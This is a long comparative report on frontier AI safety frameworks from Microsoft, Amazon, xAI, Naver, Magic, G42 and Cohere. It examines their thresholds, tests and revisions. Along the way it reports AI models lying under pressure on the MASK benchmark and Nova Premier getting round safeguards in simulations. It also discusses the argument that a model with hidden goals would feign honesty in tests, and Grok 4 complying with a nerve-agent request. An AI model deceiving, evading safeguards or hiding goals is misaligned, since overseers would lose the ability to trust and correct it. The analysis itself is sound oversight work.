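Microsoft defines loss of control as a deployed model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Microsoft added both to its list but set no thresholds for either. It writes in the appendix that it is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. Until it decides, it cannot give a model a low or a critical score for loss of control, so the rule against releasing high-risk models has no effect on that risk.

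Tying the first stage to the law has the advantage that Microsoft no longer decides by itself which models count. But it also drops the 2025 requirement to test any model that the company expected to be exceptionally capable, regardless of size. A model that the laws don't cover is now not subject to the first stage, even if Microsoft's own engineers expect it to lead the field.

The provision on fine-tuning, by contrast, extends the framework to models that other companies made. It applies if Microsoft retrains a model with more than a third of the computing power the developer used to build it. If Microsoft does not know that figure for another company's model, it assumes 10^25 operations and sets the limit at a third of that. Ordinary customisation uses far less, so the OpenAI models in Microsoft's products probably remained outside the framework in most cases.

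There is a case for ending the six-monthly deeper assessments, although it looks like a weakening. Repeating the same tests on an unchanged model will mostly produce the same results, and Microsoft kept the six-monthly benchmarks, which can send a model back to the second stage. But scheduled deeper assessments also give Microsoft a chance to use better tests. Researchers may discover a new way to draw dangerous knowledge out of an old model, and neither a general benchmark nor a record of changes to the model would necessarily reveal it.

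The change log covers some edits only as "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". Microsoft deleted the footnote that defined frontier capabilities, although a model must still demonstrate them to reach the second stage. This gives the company more discretion than in 2025 over which models reach that stage. Microsoft also removed a mention of automated monitoring of the reasoning a model writes before answering. Other edits not listed individually strengthened the framework. Experts independent of the development team now decide when to involve outside testers, and Microsoft reports how much those testers took part. It also describes how it builds threat scenarios and handles serious incidents, including reports to regulators.

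Microsoft states in its 2026 transparency report that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with the log, which records a new scope and a new schedule for deeper assessments. Either Microsoft was already reassessing models only after material changes, in which case the 2025 framework did not describe its practice, or it was following the 2025 schedule and its policy did change.

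### Slips in the text

Version 1 of Microsoft's framework contains proofreading errors. Section 4 repeats three sentences on security after one intervening paragraph, nearly word for word. The second copy omits the word "then" and puts "high" and "critical" in lowercase. A page later, the sentence the release rule depends on has a typo, requiring mitigations to keep a model's risk "at lor medium". A sentence about monitoring changes grammatical structure halfway through. The change log gives the publication date as "[8] February 2025", with the day still in the square brackets that drafters use to mark details to confirm.

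These slips are consistent with haste but do not prove it. Someone may have moved the security passage and forgotten to delete the original, which can happen in any document that several departments edit, however long they have. The brackets suggest that the publication date was still undecided late in the drafting, as it is for most publications.

The 2026 edition gives a further reason for caution about blaming the deadline. Microsoft corrected "lor medium" and removed two of the three repetitions, but the sentence on scaling up security with a model's score still appears twice. No summit was approaching this time, though the new laws may have imposed a timetable. The more serious faults also remain. An expert with a known weapon still falls between two levels, and Microsoft can still count safeguards before it gives the "pre-mitigation" score. If lack of time had caused these faults in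 2025, a year should have been enough to fix them.

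## Amazon: three thresholds and a long account of existing security

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated, but it came out within days of Microsoft's, which was published on 8 February 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), a report by Amazon staff, says the company published the framework "as part of the Paris AI summit", which points to 10 or 11 February. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index that seems to follow the order of publication, lists Amazon straight after Microsoft. The deadline was 10 February, so on this evidence Amazon either met it or missed it by a day.

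The file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9". These could be version numbers, but if they are American dates, someone completed a version on Friday 7 February and changed it on the Sunday, the day before the summit opened. The dates wouldn't show when Amazon started writing. In the introduction, Amazon thanks METR for feedback during the framework's development, so a draft had probably been in circulation for some time.

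### How high the thresholds are

Amazon sets one "critical capability threshold", a term close to Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", in each of three domains:

- Weapons: the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Cyber attacks: the model enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation.
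- AI research: the model can take over entirely from human researchers and carry out every step, from first experiments to release, in making new frontier models that pose severe risks.

For weapons and cyber attacks, the model must also provide "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search.

A model must meet several conditions to reach Amazon's weapons threshold. One that taught amateurs to grow a dangerous virus but not to spread it would not meet the threshold. A model that got one amateur in five through the whole process might not meet it either, because Amazon does not define "reliably". Anthropic's threshold is lower in the version of its policy that METR quotes, which requires only that a model "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Amazon's threshold also leaves out help for experts, which both Meta and Microsoft cover.

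The word "new" narrows Amazon's threshold for cyber attacks. If twenty of the fifty amateurs in the water plant example broke in with the model's help, but used a published flaw that the plant had never repaired, the model would have made a serious attack much easier without crossing the threshold.

The research threshold is higher still, because a model that did 90% of an AI laboratory's work would not reach it. Microsoft also reserves its critical level for full automation, but it forbids release at the level below.

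Amazon could fairly defend each high threshold on its own, because the Seoul commitments asked for the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. But the commitments also asked companies to monitor how close their models were to the thresholds, and Amazon has no lower level at which to take precautions.

### From the first test to the decision

Amazon tests its frontier models during training and before deployment, and tests deployed models again before any major update that could make them meaningfully more capable. The steps before a release are these:

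1. In a "maximal capability evaluation", testers look for the outer limits of what the model can do. They use benchmarks, attacks by expert red teams, and uplift studies.
2. If the model reaches a threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.
3. Senior leaders review and approve a plan for mitigations, including how Amazon will measure whether they work.
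4. Amazon applies the mitigations. Safety measures stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and security measures protect the weights and the safeguards themselves.
5. In a "safeguards evaluation", testers check whether the protected model is still dangerous.
6. Senior leaders read the results and make a "go/no-go decision".

Amazon measures the danger first and then the protection. This avoids the ambiguity in Microsoft's framework, where the company could count planned safeguards before it gave a model its first score. But Amazon gives no figure for adequate protection. Its one example is a safeguard that prevents "reliable elicitation" of the ability by malicious actors, a standard that would allow some attempts to succeed.

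If the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has found better ones, but it does not promise to stop developing the model. The Seoul commitments required companies "not to develop or deploy" such a model, and Amazon said in May 2024 that it was "proud to endorse" them, according to AWSInsider (2024). In December 2025, METR counted Amazon among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development.

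For weapons and cyber attacks, a ban on deployment still removes much of the danger, because most attackers could not use the model unless they stole it. It does much less about automated research, because a model that could replace Amazon's researchers would do so inside the company before any customer had access to it. Keeping the model off the market would not slow that work.

### How much of the document was new

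Appendix A fills the last three of the framework's eight pages and, by a rough word count, makes up nearly half the text. Amazon introduces it as a summary of "existing baseline security controls". These include background checks on staff, hardware tokens that employees must use to log in at least once a day, and data centre access records that Amazon keeps for at least ten years.

The main text also describes at length what Amazon already does. It lists "current" safety measures, such as filters on prompts and answers, then "existing" security and research programmes that Amazon funds or takes part in. The introduction, thresholds, testing procedure, release rule and governance arrangements together take up only about a third of the document.

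Some of the appendix is directly relevant to the theft of model weights. Amazon encrypts model data, restricts which engineers can reach it, and uses servers designed so that nobody can access the main system board. Other passages, such as the one on how Amazon ships racks of servers around the world, have little to do with frontier models. The appendix's last item repeats much of the main text's account of AI security, in places word for word.

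Amazon's description of its existing security is relevant because the Seoul commitments asked companies to explain how they protect unreleased weights, and Amazon has experience with security as a large cloud provider. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% for its security measures, the highest score of the twelve companies, although its overall score of 18% equalled the median. But Amazon does not specify which attackers its security must stop. Nor does it say what it would add once a model reached a threshold, except that "more advanced security approaches" are in development.

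Much of this material could have appeared without the Seoul commitments. AGORA's *AI Safety Summit* entry on Amazon summarises an October 2023 statement in which the company had already described its model evaluations and security measures. Amazon's later *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, answered a question about security partly by referring readers to the appendix.

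### Nova Premier: tests with the filters on

Amazon also promised to publish information about its evaluations when it launched a frontier model. In July 2025, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that the model, then the company's most capable, was below all three thresholds and safe to release.

The result for biological weapons was less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside evaluator, put 120 biology questions to the model, and three experts scored each response. The model answered 78 directly, including 61% (44) of those the experts had marked as ones it should definitely refuse. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

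Amazon's framework requires no action after such a finding, because the duty to add safeguards begins only at the threshold. The study also could not establish how far below the threshold the model was. Experts graded the model's answers, but no amateurs attempted a task with and without its help, so the study did not measure uplift. Krishna and colleagues called the analysis limited and exploratory, and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

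For cyber attacks, the testers used forty "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier showed more knowledge of security than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did not solve more of the challenges. In one challenge, it found a way to exploit a flaw, but Amazon's content filters blocked it before it could write the attack. The filters should have been off for a maximal capability evaluation, since a real attacker might get past them.

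METR found the same problem in the tests of AI research and recommended repeating some of them without the safeguards. Its conclusion that the model had not crossed the research threshold is still convincing because the margin was large. METR checked the model's work on six machine-learning tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was much worse than the reference solution.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research project. Automated judges flagged unsafe behaviour, such as getting round safeguards, in 56% of the scenarios with Nova Premier, up from 33% with Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues add that none of this behaviour crossed a critical threshold. That is little reassurance, because all three thresholds concern a model's capabilities, and a model that often ignored its safeguards but was not especially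 capable would never cross any of them.

### Nova 2.0 Lite: a larger study with fewer numbers

The January 2026 report on Nova 2.0 Lite gives comparable scores for all three models:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure, ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
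| Laboratory procedures, written answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Solving practical problems in virology | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hacking challenges with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Both newer models scored higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who average 22.1% even with internet access. A written test leaves out the practical work, so such a score does not show that an amateur could make a weapon with the model's help, which is why Amazon needed to study people as well as benchmarks.

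This time Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and judged the model to be below the weapons threshold overall. But it found "meaningful" uplift for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by extending its filters and monitoring more of the relevant topics, which its framework did not require for a model below the threshold. Krishna and colleagues do not report the size of the uplift or any test of the new filters, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold or whether the response was enough.

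The cyber tests were also more realistic. Amazon connected the model to practice networks run by Hack The Box, a security training company, and tested it first alone, then with extra information, and finally alongside a person. The model marginally improved attacks on cloud systems but did not enable moderately skilled people to find and exploit new, high-value flaws. In the benchmark challenges, it often identified a weakness but failed to exploit it. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that its capabilities "naturally align" with education and defence. The simpler explanation is that the model was not yet good enough, in which case a stronger successor may succeed where it failed.

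Krishna and colleagues also write that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release. METR's statement, which they reproduce, is narrower. METR believes the model does not cross the research threshold, and bases this mainly on results Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help it rule out severely inadequate elicitation and estimate the longest the company might use the model internally before release. The length of internal use matters because Amazon's framework restricts only deployment.

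### No sign of a revision

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary, but there is no sign that it has changed it. In December 2025, METR listed newer versions of several companies' frameworks but not of Amazon's, and the Nova 2.0 Lite report still cited the February 2025 file almost a year later.

Amazon's models have changed more quickly. In July 2026, eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that Amazon was scaling back several Nova models, including Nova Premier, to concentrate on a new frontier model. Unless Amazon revises its framework first, it will judge the new model by the same three thresholds.

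## xAI: a draft in place of a framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, published a draft instead of a finished framework. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) has eight pages, with the word "draft" on every one.

The evidence suggests that xAI met the deadline by releasing its draft on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. The file METR links to has 20 February in its name, more than a week after the summit closed, but an earlier file has 10 February. File names don't prove when a document went online. However, xAI planned to revise the draft within three months, and press reports later gave the due date as 10 May, which fits a release on 10 February.

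The two files are nearly identical. In the later one, xAI (2025) corrected a heading number and added an exception. Both versions let Grok answer dangerous requests from vetted users, such as safety auditors. The later one also lets it answer when the information is "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". Such an answer gives little uplift by itself, but a model can also help by combining scattered facts into a plan that no single web page contains.

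### Limits on test scores

xAI divided the dangers into malicious use and loss of control, and proposed to measure both mainly on public benchmarks. Under malicious use, it concentrated on attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or on critical infrastructure, that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both figures are a hundredth of those in Alaga and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe.

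The draft has a table of six benchmarks. xAI wrote each limit as "X%" with an example beside it, and left the real limits to a future version.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Example limit | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory skills in virology | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best models 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology, multiple choice | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
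| ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench | Repairing altered laboratory procedures, multiple choice | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, written answers | 20% | Human experts 38.4% |
| Cybench | 40 professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | Best model 35%, with ten attempts |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge of computer security, multiple choice | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

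A limit of this kind is easier to check than the thresholds of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anyone with access to the model can run a public test and compare the result with the limit, so the Seoul requirement that people should be able to assess a breach would be easy to meet.

But a score does not show what people can do with the model. In the example of the water plant, a model might answer 60% of the questions on computer security without helping a single amateur break in, while another that answered 45% might help twenty do so. xAI did not explain why the risk should become intolerable at 50%, or at any other figure, although the Seoul commitments asked companies to explain their thresholds.

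It is also unclear whether the limits apply to a model with or without its safeguards. GPT-4, released in 2023, already scored well above the example limit for hazardous biology, so a limit on models without safeguards would have ruled out anything nearly as knowledgeable. xAI wrote that safeguards are adequate "only if" the scores stay within the limits, which suggests that it meant models with safeguards. In that case, a low score may show only that the model refused the questions. Zach Stein-Perlman's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a critique by the head of the watchdog AI Lab Watch, argues that a dangerous model should instead be judged by how well its safeguards withstand attack.

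xAI's later results show how much depends on this choice. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives scores for a small coding model with its safeguards removed. It scored 28.7% on the virology test, 72.0% on hazardous biology and 62.1% on computer security, all above the example limits. It stayed below the limits on Cybench and, by a tenth of a percentage point, on BioLP-bench. xAI considered this model less dangerous than Grok 4, its main model at the time.

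Even a firm limit would not have determined whether xAI could release a model. The company wrote that the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark, for example if a model good at hacking helped defenders more than attackers.

### Lying as a measure of control

For loss of control, xAI proposed the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model a question twice, once neutrally and once with a reason to lie. In an example that Stein-Perlman quotes, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no to the neutral question, it has lied. xAI gave 50% as an example limit.

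xAI also proposed to test what a model prefers. One measure was the correlation between how much a model likes an outcome and how much power the outcome gives it. The example limit was 0 for coercive power and 0.5 for other kinds, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that scored 0.4 for non-coercive power would pass, even though it tended to prefer outcomes that gave it more. Other limits covered a model's wish to spread AI systems like itself and its willingness to let people change its values.

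Stein-Perlman's main objection to MASK is that a model with secret goals would behave honestly in tests so that people would trust and deploy it. He also argues that when a model lies because a prompt encourages it, this has little to do with pursuing its own goals. He considers 50% far too high, especially since evasions and refusals do not count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

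These objections show that a good score is weak evidence of safety. A bad score is more informative, because people cannot properly supervise a model that lies to them whenever its instructions give it a reason to.

### What the draft left out

xAI used the phrase "intend to" about a dozen times. It described procedures that "could be used" to make its models safer and safeguards that it "may potentially utilize". A few promises were firmer. xAI said that it would have internal and outside teams attack Grok's safeguards, and that employees would be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously.

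In March 2025, METR found five of its nine common elements in the draft. The missing ones were conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, a commitment on elicitation, and accountability. Counting accountability as missing is a little harsh, since xAI intended to make someone responsible for each of three areas: weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The lack of an elicitation commitment is more serious here than it would be in most frameworks, because xAI relied heavily on scores.

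The draft's closest equivalent to a halting clause was a promise to shut down a system temporarily if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. That promise covers an emergency with a system already running, whereas the Seoul commitments asked for a promise not to develop or deploy such a model in the first place.

The draft also applied only to "future models not currently in development". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, ends with a data disclosure that lists approximate training start dates. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both began training around September 2024, so the draft did not cover either. Grok 4.1 began training around May 2025, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is from November, three months after a new framework replaced the draft. The draft therefore covered none of the main Grok models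 that xAI released while it was the company's current policy.

### The revision that came late

xAI wrote on the first page of its draft, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." The Midas Project noticed when the 10 May deadline passed without an update. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported the group's finding, as did Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch, quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Both reports place the draft's release at the Seoul summit "in February", evidently a mistake for Paris.

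In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI published the finished framework on 20 August 2025, more than three months after its own deadline and six months after the Paris deadline. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025), which describes the model's safety tests, has the same date.

The word "draft" was arguably an honest label. xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed", gave example numbers where Meta and Microsoft gave almost none, and invited researchers to contribute better benchmarks. It also gave itself another deadline three months later, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to get past the summit.

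xAI may instead have used a draft to meet the deadline without committing itself to anything. The draft postponed the thresholds, omitted the promise to stop, and exempted every model the company was working on, so it barely constrained xAI. xAI then missed its own deadline for the framework and released a major model before finishing it. This suggests that xAI did not treat the work as urgent after the summit, although it doesn't show what anyone there intended in February.

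The draft did not fulfil the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed to set actual thresholds. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that it "largely consisted of placeholders". That description fits the draft's limits but not its choice of benchmarks, most of which xAI later used.

### The August 2025 framework

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the finished version, applied to existing models and contained two firm limits for deployment:

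- Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- It must lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK.

In the extra time, xAI had worked with outside experts to identify five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, including planning, obtaining materials and laboratory methods. It now used filters to block detailed help with these steps. But it had dropped the six example limits on dangerous knowledge and skill, along with the tests of a model's preferences.

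Dropping the limits made some sense for biology and chemistry. If a model already has dangerous knowledge, its safety depends on the safeguards, so xAI needed a standard for those. But the standard it chose was weak. Stein-Perlman notes that xAI did not say whether the 1 in 20 includes jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker who finds one reliable trick can use it for every question. Outsiders also cannot run an internal test, so xAI had given up the main advantage of its draft. Stein-Perlman reports that about a week after xAI claimed to have safeguards in place, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin. It later began to refuse.

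For cyber attacks, xAI relied on its models' ordinary refusals because independent tests had found the models less capable than a human professional. It set no score at which it would reconsider. Stein-Perlman notes that Grok 4's results on the cyber benchmarks were already well above the example limits in the draft.

xAI also softened other promises. In February, it wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, but in August it wrote only that it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted. It likewise changed its wording on the temporary shutdown from something it would do to something it might do.

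xAI had earlier stated only an intention on security, but it now claimed that its measures were sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. Stein-Perlman finds this implausible, partly because Musk said a week later that an engineer had taken all of the company's code. Code is not the same as model weights, but such a theft suggests that xAI had poor protection against its own staff.

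### A model above the limit

On 26 August, six days after setting its 50% limit on MASK, xAI reported that Grok Code Fast 1 had scored 71.9%. It released the model anyway, explaining that the model was for coding, that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, and that the result therefore did "not currently pose serious concerns". The model card does not mention the limit.

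The explanation is weak because, as Stein-Perlman observes, the limit had no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledges elsewhere in the card that people can use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. The Information reported the release as a breach of xAI's policy. xAI could have argued that its framework let it weigh benefits against a bad benchmark result, but it did not do so in the card, and that argument would have made the limit little more than a recommendation.

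Later models came close to the limit. According to the Microsoft model catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, Grok 4 Fast lied in 47% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, so it exceeded the limit only when it did not reason. Gallagher gives 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, though she calls this an "honesty rate", presumably by mistake.

### From two numbers to none

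xAI renamed the document on 30 December 2025 and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier models. xAI kept both limits and made the people responsible for each risk carry out periodic audits. Under the California law, a breach like the one in August could lead to a fine, of up to $1 million according to Gallagher.

The December text also has an obvious copying error. The title of an unrelated paper and a stray page number, apparently from the foot of a page in the August file, interrupt a sentence about laboratory procedures. The August version skips from section 4 to section 6. Because these later versions also contain careless mistakes, the misnumbered heading in the first draft is poor evidence of a rush before Paris.

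xAI's next version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. It borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice and adds harmful manipulation as a separate risk. For the first time, xAI promised to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. That is much closer to the halting clause that the Seoul commitments required.

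But the new framework sets no numerical limits and names no benchmarks. It refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without describing them, so readers cannot tell what would make a risk unacceptable. A week later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, with a failing grade. The index rates companies as a whole, so the grade does not reflect the framework alone.

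xAI still publishes MASK results, including in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August. Under the current framework, no score on that test would by itself prevent a release.

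## Smaller signatories: Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and Nvidia

Five other signatories published documents that METR counts as safety frameworks. Naver and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024, long before the Paris deadline. G42 and Cohere followed in the days around the summit, and Nvidia shortly afterwards. Signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", and these five companies interpreted that phrase very differently.

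### Naver: a schedule and a matrix

Naver is a South Korean internet search and shopping company that develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. It announced its framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after making the Seoul commitments. METR lists Naver's framework after Magic's, which came out in July, probably because METR links to the English text of 7 August.

Naver (2024) covers two dangers, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse is biochemical weapons.

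For loss of control, Naver sorts AI systems by technological level. Ordinary large models have no evaluation schedule. Frontier models have the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years, and Naver aims to evaluate them every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. It allows computing power as a proxy for performance, so it would
immediately evaluate a new model trained with six times the computing power of the last one, even if the previous evaluation was only a month earlier. For "future AI", it will set a schedule once the capabilities become clearer.

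This is a definite timetable, which METR did not find in Meta's framework in March 2025. But Naver's framework specifies no test for loss of control and no result that would count as alarming, so a team evaluating a model every three months would not learn from it what to look for.

For misuse, Naver uses a matrix:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
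| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver gives the example of a system for developing biochemical materials, which it would open only to people with specific qualifications. If a general chatbot had the same ability, Naver would block that ability before releasing the chatbot to everyone.

The bottom right-hand box looks like a halting clause, but it applies only to deployment and may be temporary. Naver wrote in its press release that it withholds any system with a high need for safeguards, whatever the system's purpose, until it has reduced the risks. Naver gives no rule for telling a low need from a high one, so in the water plant example its staff would have to decide whether twenty break-ins put the model in the right-hand column. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

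Naver's choice of dangers fits the Seoul wording, since few harms are more severe than human disempowerment, but most of the practical work it describes concerns other problems. It tests its models with Korean datasets on social bias and sensitive questions, and in April 2024 it held a public contest to provoke harmful answers. The contest's seven categories included disinformation and cyber attacks, but not weapons or loss of control. Naver argues that safety depends partly on language and culture, and a Korean developer is well placed to test for that, but tests for bias do not measure whether people could lose control of a system.

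Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, replaced the 2024 version, which the company now calls the "Beta". The new version covers services instead of individual models. Naver explains that a service now often combines several models, some from other companies, and that the same model can carry different risks in different services. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, was another reason for the change.

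The new framework protects users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem" against three kinds of harm: to life and physical safety, to economic value, and through unjust discrimination. It no longer covers loss of control, and it drops the three-month schedule and the box marked "do not deploy". A service in the highest risk category must have an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards. Naver decides whether the service meets the company's safety standards, but does not specify what happens if the service fails.

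Naver's arrangements for carrying out the policy are more concrete than before. It set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026 and describes three layers of oversight, from the teams that run each service up to the board. According to the Korean news outlet Edaily, Naver had already used the new review process on AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June. The new policy may suit a company whose main business is consumer services, but it is much further from the Seoul commitments than the document it replaced.

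### Magic: a coding score that triggers the real tests

Magic published its *AGI Readiness Policy* about seven months before the company was listed as a signatory. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as people can. The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, help with biological weapons, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running.

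Magic postponed the expensive work of testing for dangerous capabilities until its models reached a set level of programming skill. It would first measure that skill with LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. Once a model scored above 50%, Magic had to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests, and a plan for acting on the results, to its policy before it developed the model much further or released it to the public.

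This means a company with a weak model doesn't have to test whether it can help with weapons. Outsiders with access to the model can also check the score. Programming skill is a sensible warning sign for cyber attacks and automated research, but a less direct one for biology. METR groups Magic with xAI because both rely heavily on benchmark scores. However, xAI's draft treated a score as the limit of acceptable risk, while Magic used it to decide when to look more closely. A poorly chosen score therefore does less damage in Magic's policy, as long as the model reaches it before becoming dangerous.

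Magic's biological level, as METR quotes it, is reached when a model enables a non-expert to make "a viable pandemic agent" or an expert to make a new biological threat. This is stricter than Amazon's threshold, because it covers help for experts and does not require help with using the weapon. But Magic called its levels "illustrative" and had not yet written the tests. It promised to develop the tests, with advice from experts, before it deployed frontier coding models.

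Magic's policy was thus a plan to finish a framework when its models became good enough to need one. It focused on severe risks, as the Seoul wording required, and the postponement seems reasonable for a company with no frontier model. METR credits Magic with conditions for halting development but not deployment, and Amazon with the reverse. The lack of deployment conditions may matter less than it seems, because Magic's promise to have tests ready would itself delay the release of a frontier model. METR listed no newer version of the policy in December 2025.

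### G42: two thresholds and two ladders of safeguards

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, published its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported the launch that day.

According to the text METR quotes, a model can reach G42's biological threshold by enabling a person with only introductory experience in biology to develop a biological weapon, either through detailed advice or by automating parts of the process. It can also reach the threshold by helping someone design a new biological weapon with much greater potential for damage. Like Microsoft's levels, this threshold doesn't properly cover a model that greatly speeds up an expert's work on a known weapon. G42 does consider biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems that propose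 new biological structures such as proteins, but admits that there is less research on how to test them and make them safe.

On its website, G42 describes its second threshold, offensive cybersecurity, as "Enabling automated cyberattacks". Advice that left a person to carry out the attack by hand would not meet this description. Unlike Amazon's threshold, G42's does not require the attack to use a new flaw.

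G42 said in its press release that the framework had thresholds for biological threats, cyber attacks and "autonomous decision-making risks". But on its website, G42 describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions, and METR lists only the biological and cyber domains.

G42 separates safeguards against misuse from safeguards against theft, with four levels of each:

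| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | No significant security risk, so open-source release is possible |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filters on prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, gradual release, adversarial testing | Encryption, access that requires several parties, checks on every user and device |
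| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models" | "Maximum security measures" |

Two scales make sense because encrypting the weights is meant to stop theft, while filtering prompts is meant to stop customers from getting a weapon out of the model, and neither safeguard can replace the other. But the website is least specific about level 4, which is for the most dangerous models.

G42 thanks METR and SaferAI for their help with its framework. Both organisations also assess such frameworks, which may be one reason G42's covers so much of what assessors look for. In March 2025, METR found all nine of its common elements in G42's framework, including conditions for halting deployment and development. Among the other companies that published their first framework around the Paris deadline, only Microsoft had all nine.

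Much of this was still a plan in February 2025. G42 set out a timetable with three phases. It would set up its governance, basic security and "capability definitions" in the first six months, then expand monitoring and red-teaming in the next six. A company needs the definitions to know when it has to act, so the thresholds may not have worked fully before August 2025.

A governance board under Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, oversees G42's framework. The company also promised annual outside reviews and transparency reports. To put the framework into practice, it launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public ranking that, according to Fast Company Middle East, measures AI models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The framework had no threshold for chemistry, so a bad chemistry result would not by itself have triggered any of its measures.

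G42's document comes closest of the five to what the Seoul commitments described. It focuses on severe risks, sets thresholds and includes a promise to stop. METR listed no revised version in December 2025.

### Cohere: the case against planning for catastrophe

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* on 11 February 2025, the second day of the summit and a day after the deadline. The document is dated only by month, and METR lists it between G42's framework of 6 February and Microsoft's of 8 February, so it may have been online before the deadline.

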